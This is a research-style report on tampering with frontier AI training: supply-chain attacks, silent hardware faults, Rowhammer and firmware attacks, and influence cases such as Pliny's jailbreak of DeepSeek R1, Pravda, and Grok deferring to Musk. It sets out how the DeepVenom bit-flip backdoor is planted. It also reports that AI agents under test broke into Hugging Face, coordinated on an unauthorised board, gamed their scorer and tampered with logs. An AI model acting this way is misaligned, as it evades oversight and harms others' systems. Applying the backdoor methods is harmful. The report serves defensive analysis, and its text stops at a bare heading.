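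Using a downloaded model can also require running its author's code. Li and colleagues found that this was true of nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face. Frontier developers write most of their own model code, so they are less exposed when training their main models. But a small team might still run such code on the computers used for that training if it tests a downloaded model there.

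An attacker who broke into Hugging Face might be able to replace a popular file without deceiving its author. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored their test, and they also tried to tamper with logs.

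Malicious datasets may have been one way the agents got in. A discussion of the investigation on LessWrong, an online forum, quotes an agent that refused to take part because it suspected another of uploading such datasets to run code. The break-in shows that capable attackers can breach a major hub, but not that they could have replaced a widely used model or dataset unnoticed, which the agents were not trying to do.

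### What could reveal tampering in a large run

Many developers pin their dependencies, keeping a chosen version until they decide to change it. This protects them from malicious updates that people discover quickly. A developer that always waited two weeks before installing a new release would have avoided the compromised versions of PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM, but not those of xz. Waiting also delays security fixes.

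A pinned version name is not always enough, because an attacker may be able to attach the name to different code. BoostSecurity reports that TeamPCP did this with 75 of the 76 version names for a Trivy add-on. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is safer because replacing the file almost certainly changes the checksum. But if the file was already malicious when the developer recorded its checksum, every later check will pass.

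Comparing a package with its public source code would help in some of these cases. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack Part 2* (2026) reports that the malicious LiteLLM versions never appeared in the project's official code repository. The released xz files also contained a script that was missing from the project's repository. This comparison would not catch malicious code that a trusted maintainer added to the repository.

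Digital signatures have a similar weakness. The attackers behind Miasma took over Red Hat's publishing credentials, so their malicious packages carried signatures meant to prove where software came from. Clifford and colleagues had warned that a signature shows only that someone with access to the signing key approved a file. The customer still has to trust everything that went into making the file.

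Checksums can protect training data too. A developer could record a checksum for each batch after screening and compare it with the checksum of the data that reaches the chips. This would reveal inserted documents and, if the developer also recorded the planned order, rearranged ones. It would miss a change to the loss, because the data would be unchanged. It could also fail if the malicious code controlled the checking program.

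During training, engineers watch a graph of the loss for sudden changes. Four batches of pure gibberish might produce a visible spike, but poisoned documents scattered across batches would be much harder to see. If one poisoned document had a loss 5 points higher than the rest, it would raise the average for a batch of 1,024 documents by only about 0.005. Malicious code can also leave its own loss out of the reported figure. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reported loss stayed close to that of a clean run, so they suggest also monitoring how much each layer of the model changes.

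Repeating part of the run on separately checked software would be a stronger test. A developer could divide the run into 1,000 equal stretches and repeat ten of them, each from a saved checkpoint, using about 1% of the original computation. If an attacker had scattered 250 poisoned documents at random, about 22% of the stretches would contain at least one, and the ten repeats would have a 92% chance of including an affected stretch. If all the poison were in a single stretch, the chance would be 1%.

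The developer would also have to tell tampering apart from harmless differences between the two runs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that training results vary with hardware and system randomness, and Chen and colleagues found small rounding differences with every compiler they tested. Using identical software for both runs would remove many of these differences, but any malicious code in it would then alter both runs in the same way.

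## Measurements of hardware faults and attacks on accelerators

Accelerators, the chips that do nearly all the arithmetic in training, occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error, even when the training software is genuine. These random errors have spoiled some models, but nobody has reported one that gave a model a behaviour an attacker could use. Researchers have planted a backdoor by deliberately flipping bits in memory during training, though only in small image models on a computer they shared with the victim. An attacker who controlled a server's firmware could do far more, but would usually need physical access or a compromised supplier to gain that control.

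### What one wrong bit can do

A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Its effect on a number depends on which bit it hits. Many developers train in a format called bfloat16, which uses one bit for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and seven for the fraction m. The number's value is normally

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128).

A weight of 0.015625 is 2⁻⁶, so s = 0, e = 121 (01111001 in binary) and m = 0. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes this weight.

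| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01575 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078 |
| Sign | −0.015625 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 8.5 × 10⁻²² |
| Highest exponent bit | About 5.3 × 10³⁶ |

Flipping a bit in the fraction changes a number by at most half its value. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, and flipping it usually multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Later calculations may then overflow and produce NaN ("not a number"), a code for an invalid result.

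*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes over three million hours of simulated faults in a graphics chip's circuits. Most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, and wrong results tended to appear in regular patterns. Experiments that flip one random bit therefore only roughly imitate a defective chip.

### How often chips miscalculate

Meta (2025) reports silent data corruption in about one device in a thousand, and Google reports similar figures. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports between 318 and 1,857 affected chips per million on eleven computing platforms, and attributes them to manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. Among known defective accelerators checked while running training jobs, the median chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking,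 or about one every 45 days.

If one in a thousand of the 6,144 chips used for Beam's pretraining was defective, and each defective chip made errors at that median rate, the run would have contained about four errors. The real number could be much higher, because a few very bad chips can produce most of the errors without affecting the median.

Reports from large training runs also suggest that silent errors are uncommon but occur regularly. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's finding that silent errors caused six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two for an early Gemini model. Ordinary breakdowns are far more frequent. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites a rate of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours in Meta's training on 16,000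 chips, which would mean roughly 470 failures in 54 days.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google repeated any training step that looked suspicious, about 0.25% of all steps, and that 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error. That is about one detected error per 6,700 steps, not counting errors that never looked suspicious.

### What random errors did to models

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they silently corrupted data. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that made healthy machines produce exactly the same results, so any difference came from the faults.

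The errors usually had little effect on a single training step. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was 5.1% as large as the correct gradient. In a run that averaged gradients from 500 machines, one such machine would shift the average by about 0.01% to 0.2%, depending on how similar the machines' gradients were.

During pretraining, the models on faulty machines had almost the same loss as the healthy model, but their weights gradually drifted from the healthy model's. The model on one machine did not drift for the first 450 steps, then diverged quickly. Most of the models drifted at similar rates, although some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues concluded that an error mainly changes the course of training slightly, and that training itself then widens the difference between the models.

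When the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one set of questions, all but one of the faulty machines' models differed from the healthy machine's model on at most 6.2% of answers, while changing the order of the training data on a healthy machine changed 6.7%. The remaining model's loss spiked near the end of training, and its final accuracy was zero, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model.

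Meta is more pessimistic about long runs, warning that corrupted gradients can accumulate for weeks or months until training stops making progress. Ma and colleagues' runs may have been too short to show this. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that faults caused both brief loss spikes and lasting drift in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. None of these experiments looked for planted behaviour, but there is no reason to expect an error unconnected to any trigger to produce behaviour useful to an attacker.

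### How developers look for faulty chips

Tests before use miss most defects. For one type of Google server, a few days of testing after installation caught 12% of the defective machines that the company eventually found. Later tests caught another 29%. Investigating crashes and other suspicious events caught 49%, and checks built into important software caught the remaining 10%.

Meta's most thorough scan checks each machine every 45 to 60 days, so a chip could start failing after one scan and corrupt a four-week training run before the next. A faster test covers Meta's machines within days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect errors during training, drawing on 35 million chip-hours.

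Detectors also tend to miss small errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested one on two language models with about a billion weights or fewer. The detector caught 63% of the injected faults in one model and 71% in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught 78% to 86% of faults that changed 100,000 numbers, but only 41% to 43% of those that changed ten. An attacker who needed to change only a few numbers would therefore be harder to detect.

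Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare "shadow" machine that repeats one other machine's work at each step and compares the results. If it checked a random one of 500 machines at each step, it would have a 2% chance of catching at least one of ten separate one-step errors. A chip that made errors at every step would be much easier to find.

### Flipping bits in graphics memory

Computer memory stores bits as small electric charges. Rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of memory can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an attack known as Rowhammer. The attacker only needs to run a program on the machine and does not need permission to access anyone else's data.

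*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show that Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, works on a separate graphics card. The attack produced eight bit flips across the four memory banks tested on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Flipping one exponent bit in a single weight cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flips in a weight's fraction bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

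A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced thousands of times as many flips on the same card.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | About 73,000 |
| RTX A4500 | About 75,000 |
| RTX A5000 | About 378,000 |
| RTX A6000 | About 114,000 |
| A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, A30 | None |

These counts come from tests with error-correcting memory turned off. Such memory stores extra bits that let the card correct one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two. If three bits are wrong, the card may change the block to a different wrong value without flagging it as corrupt.

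Error correction, which NVIDIA had recommended as a defence, stops nearly all the bit flips. But with it turned on, the A6000 still had about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which forced a reset. The researchers also found one three-bit error that the card did not detect, and used it to take full control of the host computer. Some detected errors could also be used in an attack, because the card kept computing for about ten milliseconds before it shut down. Finding suitable errors took four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

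None of the vulnerable cards is the kind used for frontier training, which relies on chips with high-bandwidth memory. Researchers tested two NVIDIA cards with this memory, the A100 and the A30, and found no bit flips. This does not prove that such memory is safe. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests of an older version in which bits flipped after about 20,000 rapid accesses to a row, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. Newer versions also correct errors inside the memory, which could hide flips from researchers.

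The attacker's need to share a machine with the target is a bigger obstacle. An outsider might rent time on the same card as a small company, but a frontier developer normally has its training machines to itself, and NVIDIA's confidential computing assigns whole accelerators to one customer. Malicious code in a software package would already be on the machine, but it could often alter the training data without Rowhammer. Rowhammer would be more useful to code with limited permissions, such as a small test job, because it could give that code control of the whole computer.

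### DeepVenom

A backdoor that exists only in a running model's memory disappears when the model is reloaded from storage. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues) describes planting such a backdoor by flipping a single bit in a finished model. In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2024) flipped bits during training so that the victim would save the backdoor with the finished model.

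In this scenario, the victim downloads a clean public image model and fine-tunes it on clean data. The attacker fine-tunes copies of the same model beforehand to work out which bits to flip, and designs a small visual pattern as the trigger. The attacker then uses Rowhammer to flip those bits in the victim's model. Because further training weakens the backdoor, the attack usually takes several rounds.

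In models with 11 million to 138 million weights, between 11 and 49 flips were enough for an average attack success rate of 97.8%, judged on one prediction per image. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. Some of the success came from the trigger itself, which produced the attacker's answer in 1.5% to 58.6% of tests without any flips. *WBP* (Cai, 2024) reports a similar attack with an average success rate of 99.3%.

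DeepVenom's attacker had several advantages:

- The attacker knew the exact model from which the victim started.
- The attacker had 5% of the victim's training data. With only 1%, the success rate fell to between 40% and 48% on the two models tested.
- The attacker's program ran on the same computer and could follow the progress of training.
- The victim trained on an ordinary processor. When the researchers tested a graphics card, they changed the bits through software instead of attacking its memory.

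Differences in training settings could also weaken the attack. In the worst case, when the victim used a different optimiser (the method for updating weights) and learning rate, the success rate was 58%. Preventing weights from leaving their normal range cut the average success rate on two models to about 40%. An attacker who expected this defence could bring the success rate back up to about 92%, but needed around 50 flips instead of fewer than 20.

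### Aiming flips at a frontier run

Beam has about 3,600 times as many weights as the largest model in the DeepVenom experiments. More importantly, an outsider has never seen a frontier model's random starting weights, so has no matching copy to practise on. DeepVenom's flips worked on separately fine-tuned copies of one model. Nobody seems to have tested whether they work on models pretrained from different random weights, whose learned features are usually arranged differently.

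The attacker would also have to find the right weights among thousands of chips. In many large runs, chips calculate with a rounded working copy of the weights and rebuild it after every step from a more precise master copy. A bit flip in the working copy would last one step and influence later training only through a distorted gradient, while a flip in the master copy would last longer and spread to every working copy. A shadow machine that took its weights from the same master copy would not detect that second kind of flip.

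Random faults could not plausibly create a backdoor by chance. In the smallest successful attack, the researchers flipped 11 bits in a model with 11 million weights. If each weight takes up 32 bits, the chance of 11 random flips hitting exactly that set is about one in 10⁸⁶. Other sets of bits would probably work too, but an accidental backdoor would be likely only if an astronomical number of them did.

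Repeating parts of the run from saved checkpoints could expose deliberate bit flips. If the attacker flipped bits in ten out of 1,000 stretches of the run, repeating ten random stretches would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. A better chance would require repeating more of the run.

### Firmware and management controllers

Most data-centre servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in controller software from AMI, which several server makers use. Anyone who could reach an affected controller over a network could take it over without a password. In June, the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers had exploited.

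Later that year, another security company, Binarly, showed that altered firmware could pass the signature checks on some Supermicro controllers. The attacker would first need administrator access to the controller, but the altered firmware could remain after the server's operating system was reinstalled.

Operators usually keep management controllers on a separate internal network, so the AMI flaw is most useful to someone who has already broken in. At a frontier developer's own data centre, that person would be an intruder, not an outside actor. But if the developer rents its machines, an outside actor could gain initial access by compromising the cloud provider's controllers. Infecting a controller before delivery would also work, but requires access to the factory, a supplier or the shipment. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe American intelligence officers intercepting network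 equipment in transit to install backdoors.

Accelerator firmware is better protected. NVIDIA's data-centre chips check the firmware's digital signature, and recent ones support attestation, in which the chip uses a key built in during manufacture to sign a report of the firmware it is running. The customer can compare this report with values that NVIDIA publishes. This should reveal replaced firmware, but not a flaw in genuine firmware or malicious code that NVIDIA signed by mistake.

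Physical access can undermine attestation too. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's memory and its processor. They extracted attestation keys from Intel processors and could also make an AI job appear to have NVIDIA's confidential-computing protections when it did not. The attack did not change the accelerator's firmware. It required control of the server's operating system as well as physical access, so a corrupt data-centre employee could attempt it much more easily than a remote attacker.

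Control of a server would be far more useful than a few bit flips, because the attacker could insert poisoned text as the server loaded its share of the data, without knowing where any weight was stored. One machine might be enough, since each of Beam's pretraining chips accounted on average for about 3.9 billion tokens, over 9,000 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Controlling only an accelerator would be less convenient, because its firmware handles streams of numbers and would have to distinguish text, weights and gradients.

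Repeating parts of the run on different machines would be a strong test in this case, because malicious firmware on one server would not affect its replacement unless the attacker had infected the whole shipment. No published experiment has planted a backdoor in a language model through server or accelerator firmware, so it is unclear how much work it would take to adapt such firmware to a developer's private training software.

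## Signs of outside influence in released models

No public evidence traces odd behaviour in a released model to an outsider who corrupted its training data, though people have blamed planted text in several cases. The best-documented outside influence comes from Chinese state media. Its wording is common in web datasets, and it probably makes chatbots' answers more favourable to China's government when people ask questions in Chinese. As far as anyone knows, the Chinese state wrote that text for human readers.

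### Why the cause is hard to establish

A chatbot could give the same praise for a brand of marmalade for three different reasons. It may have learned to do so from articles the maker planted, it may have learned from genuine reviews, or it may have just found a page praising the brand through a web search (called retrieval).

Where a product allows it, turning off web search rules out retrieval as the source of an answer. It is harder to tell whether a model learned something from planted text or from ordinary training data, because the two differ in who wrote the text and why, which can't be determined from the model's answers.

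The word "poisoning" adds to the confusion because it is also used for attacks that don't involve training. *All you need to poison an LLM is 13 words* quotes a 404 Media report that 13 words of user-written text are often enough to manipulate AI search tools. That research concerns pages the tools read while answering. Such a page has no effect once the search tool no longer finds it, whereas a behaviour learned in training remains in the weights.

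### Pliny's jailbreaks

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a well-known jailbreaker who publishes prompts that make models ignore their safety training. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a short request that made DeepSeek's R1 model drop its safeguards by telling it to look into Pliny's work and then behave like the models Pliny had jailbroken. The request worked without an internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

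Banerjee and Aarne treat this as an established backdoor, but they cite only that post, which contains no evidence from R1's training data, no success rate and no comparison with other prompts. Since the request included an instruction for R1 to act as if it had no restrictions, it might have worked just as well with an invented name in place of Pliny's. R1 could also have learned who Pliny was from ordinary articles and online discussion.

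R1's weights are public, so anyone could compare its responses to the real name and to invented ones over many samples. They could also check whether R1 can complete distinctive passages from the collection. DeepSeek's crawler quite plausibly collected a popular code repository, but whether this caused the jailbreak is still untested.

In a similar case around the same time, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max using instructions placed online months earlier. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, some observers called this training-data poisoning. Pliny instead said that the model's search tool had fetched the instructions.

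### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

If only one article in a thousand survived curation, a year's output would add 3,600 documents to a training set, so some of it has probably reached one. Whether it changed any answers is another matter. Several groups have put the claims of Russian propaganda sites to chatbots and counted how often the chatbots repeated them:

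- NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the network, as reported in infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).
- Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers.
- The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).
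- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers 128 answers from each of two models on contested topics that mainstream media had barely covered.

| Audit | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 70% and 71% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this range. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own prompts included claims that reputable media had widely debunked, while GDI deliberately chose topics with little coverage.

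Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the problem to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. Only 34 of the 416 answers they examined linked to Pravda sites, nearly all in response to very specific questions. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across every kind of question.

This is good evidence about search but weaker evidence about training. A link shows what a chatbot retrieved, regardless of what its training data contained. Planted text should also have the most influence in training on subjects with little other coverage, so problems with obscure questions could come from either search or training. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. The false claims without a Pravda link could have come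 from other websites, training or guesswork. According to an appendix to the article, the researchers let each chatbot decide whether to search, so the results cannot separate these possibilities.

Later work also points mainly to retrieval. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Because the study counted citations, it could not have detected influence that came only from training.

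NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that chatbots did well on 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late for most of the models' pretraining, so this test, too, largely measured how chatbots handle what they find online.

Russian operators' intentions are better documented. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками* (2026). They describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through imitation encyclopedias and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The agency built at least three of the encyclopedias, but the hosting company later blocked them. The documents do not show that any model changed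 as a result.

### State-scripted news in Chinese

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger case for influence through training. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset made from Common Crawl, for long word sequences shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% had matches.

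The researchers could not search commercial companies' data, so they tested whether the companies' models had memorised text. They gave the models the first 10 words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on such text, but it can't show how much.

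To test the effect, they continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, and then gave it standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less. Unlike most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, the effect outlasted post-training, perhaps because the post-training was in English and the test questions were in Chinese.

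Commercial models behave similarly. On the project's website, Waight and colleagues report that human raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to be more favourable to governments with tighter media control when answering in the local language.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of these results could have a more innocent explanation, and they believe the influence has so far been unintentional. Together, the studies make it likely that text from an outside institution has changed released models. But the state produced that text on an enormous scale, and its effect is a general slant that anyone who speaks both languages can find. A backdoor would have to be far more precise and better hidden.

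### Campaigns to feed crawlers bad text

Some opponents of AI are openly trying to damage future models. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes Nepenthes, a tarpit that traps crawlers and can feed them gibberish. Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to corrupted text. Futurism reports that the campaign's members are said to work for major American AI companies.

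According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the campaign was inspired by Souly and colleagues' finding that a few malicious documents can be enough to poison a model. But those documents all taught the same rule about one trigger. Miscellaneous errors with no common trigger are more likely to affect a model's general performance, and that effect depends on the poisoned share of the data. Even 0.1% of a run like Beam's would be about 14 million documents.

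Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found only 564 documents from such projects in six months of Common Crawl. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected many more, since the creator of Nepenthes counted over 30 million visits to his site from Facebook's crawler alone. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described the movement as growing. However, there seems to be no published measurement of any effect on a released model. Chatbots already make mistakes for so many reasons that a small effect would be very hard to notice.

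### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, cites a released frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* identifies the person as Elon Musk and the model as Grok 4, made by his company xAI.

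Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that users saw similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about mangoes. Grok didn't always search for Musk's views, and in one case, another user reported that it looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

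Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives it, did not mention Musk's opinions. Willison guessed that Grok used Musk's views as a guide for its answers because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation. It added an instruction to reason independently and said it was also working on a fix to the model itself.

The case shows that a company can release a frontier model that gives one person's views special weight on certain subjects, without instructing it to. Either xAI's testing missed this or xAI did not consider it a reason to delay. Nothing suggests that an outsider was responsible. Musk's ownership of xAI is common knowledge, so nobody had to plant it in the training data, and an outsider would have had little reason to make Grok defer to Musk. An insider could have had a motive, but xAI's explanation does not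 require anyone to have tampered with the model. If that explanation is right, Grok did not have a hidden loyalty in the strict sense, because nobody intended it.

Users also noticed this quickly because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had learned Musk's opinions in training could have favoured them without searching, and users would have had only its answers as evidence.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

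CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes behavior closer to a backdoor. The security company asked DeepSeek-R1 to complete 50 programming tasks, adding details about the customer that should not have affected the code. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such details and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

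Chance could explain the Tibet result. CrowdStrike drew five answers per task, so 27.2% is 68 of 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance would produce a difference at least that large for three or four of the other 120 combinations of details CrowdStrike tested. Chance is less likely to explain why several related subjects had the same effect, or why R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning. Western models almost never refused those requests.

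CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that the insecure code was an unintended side effect of DeepSeek training the model to follow the Communist Party's values, as Chinese law requires, which led R1 to associate these groups with bad things in general. Hostile writing about the same groups on the Chinese web might also have contributed, but CrowdStrike did not test either explanation.

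The finding is still relevant to outside tampering because it shows that a conditional flaw in a popular model can go unreported for a long time. R1's weights had been public for ten months before CrowdStrike published its finding. The effect was often stronger in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing one on R1's answers, so a developer that uses a downloaded model to write training data might inherit a flaw of this kind.

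### What developers could check

A developer can investigate such cases much more directly. Its logs record whether the chatbot searched the web before answering, and which pages it read. It can search its training data for a suspicious phrase and see how many documents contain it, where they came from and when they first appeared. It can test saved snapshots of the model to check whether the behaviour emerged before or after training on those documents. It could get stronger evidence by repeating part of the training without those documents and checking whether the behaviour still appears.

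None of the companies involved in these cases appears to have published such a check. xAI explained Grok's behaviour and published its new instructions, but offered no evidence from the training data. According to InternetUA, OpenAI responded to the Demos study by saying it filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns.

The developers of *TildeOpen LLM*, an open model, removed the Pravda network and other websites under European Union sanctions from their training data, and said they knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this. But blocking a website does not remove copies of its text on other sites. In Waight and colleagues' search of Chinese web data, only 12% of the documents that matched state media came from a known government or news site.

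## Trials of whether testing would find a planted trigger

Developers have good ways to investigate a strange behaviour once somebody notices it, but a backdoor is designed to go unnoticed. Routine testing before release would probably miss a trigger that seldom appears in ordinary text. Deliberate searches for triggers do much better, and one scanner found 88% of the simplest backdoors it was tested on. But those backdoors were planted in small models through fine-tuning, and there seems to be no published trial of such a search on a backdoor planted in pretraining.

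### What Anthropic tests before release

Anthropic has published fairly detailed reports on its testing. Its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) drew on simulated scenarios, examination of the model's internals, monitoring of early use and tests by outside organisations. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also reviewed the model's behaviour during training and did a first assessment before staff began using it. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic tested whether that model would obey hostile instructions hidden in material it read. Such a test would set off a backdoor only if the hostile text happened to contain the trigger.

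The broadest test is an automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model writes the user's messages, simulates the results of the tested model's actions and can go back to try another approach. A separate model then scores about 30 aspects of the tested model's behaviour, such as honesty and safety.

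These tests cover bad behaviour in general. One of them, Subversion Strategy, came closer to the problem of backdoors. It tested whether a model could misbehave so rarely that the misbehaviour would appear in real use but never in testing. Anthropic decided that it had failed to get Opus 4.6 to perform the task properly, and put no confidence in the result.

Anthropic does not claim that its assessment would find a backdoor. In the Opus 4.6 report, the company says it expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", and it assumes that the model may have rare forms of misbehaviour that nobody has discovered.

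Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, including data poisoning, as low, and the rest of its analysis covers only accidental misalignment. It argues, in part, that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that the rating is correct but objects that someone could plant a flaw for a smaller purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended. The rating covers only catastrophic harm, so it doesn't apply to a backdoor that merely advertises a product.

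### The chance of stumbling on a trigger

Suppose testers send a model N prompts, a fraction f of prompts contain the trigger, and the payload appears in a fraction r of the responses to those prompts. If the prompts are independent, the chance that the payload appears at least once is

1 − (1 − f·r)^N.

If the trigger is a string of ten random letters, the chance that testing would include it by accident is practically zero. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, such strings. Even if 10,000 test prompts each contained 10,000 random letters, the chance of the right string appearing anywhere would be about one in 1.4 million. Real prompts consist mostly of words, so the chance is even lower.

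The table shows the chance for triggers that occur naturally.

| How often the trigger occurs | How often it works | 2,300 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 1 million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt in a million | Always | 0.2% | 1.0% | 63% |
| One prompt in a million | One time in ten | 0.02% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| One prompt in 10,000 | Always | 21% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| One prompt in 10,000 | One time in ten | 2.3% | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |

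The first column of percentages uses the number of sessions in Anthropic's audit. A session can include many prompts, which raises the chance of finding the trigger, but sessions based on the same scenario probably cover similar subjects, which lowers it. The scenarios also differ from ordinary work, so an auditor's invented office might never contain Hu and colleagues' natural trigger, even if an agent at a particular company would encounter it every day.

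If a trigger phrase occurs in a fraction f of prompts and works a fraction r of the time, testers need about 3/(f·r) prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. A phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million and works one time in ten would require 30 million prompts. A developer could afford to run them. If each prompt and reply together came to 1,000 tokens, a model with 501 billion weights would need about 3 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $42,000 at the chip speed and price assumed earlier for screening. The real cost could be several times higher because generating text uses chips less efficiently. Writing 30 million prompts as varied as those of real users, and checking the replies, would be harder than paying for the computation.

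Some backdoors also respond to more than the intended trigger, which makes them easier for testers to find. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to various phrases referring to one American president. In one model, phrases referring to two other presidents activated the backdoor in up to 97% of tests. But Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data made a trigger more precise, so a backdoor planted early in a long pretraining run may be less likely to be activated by accident.

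### Whether anyone would notice the payload

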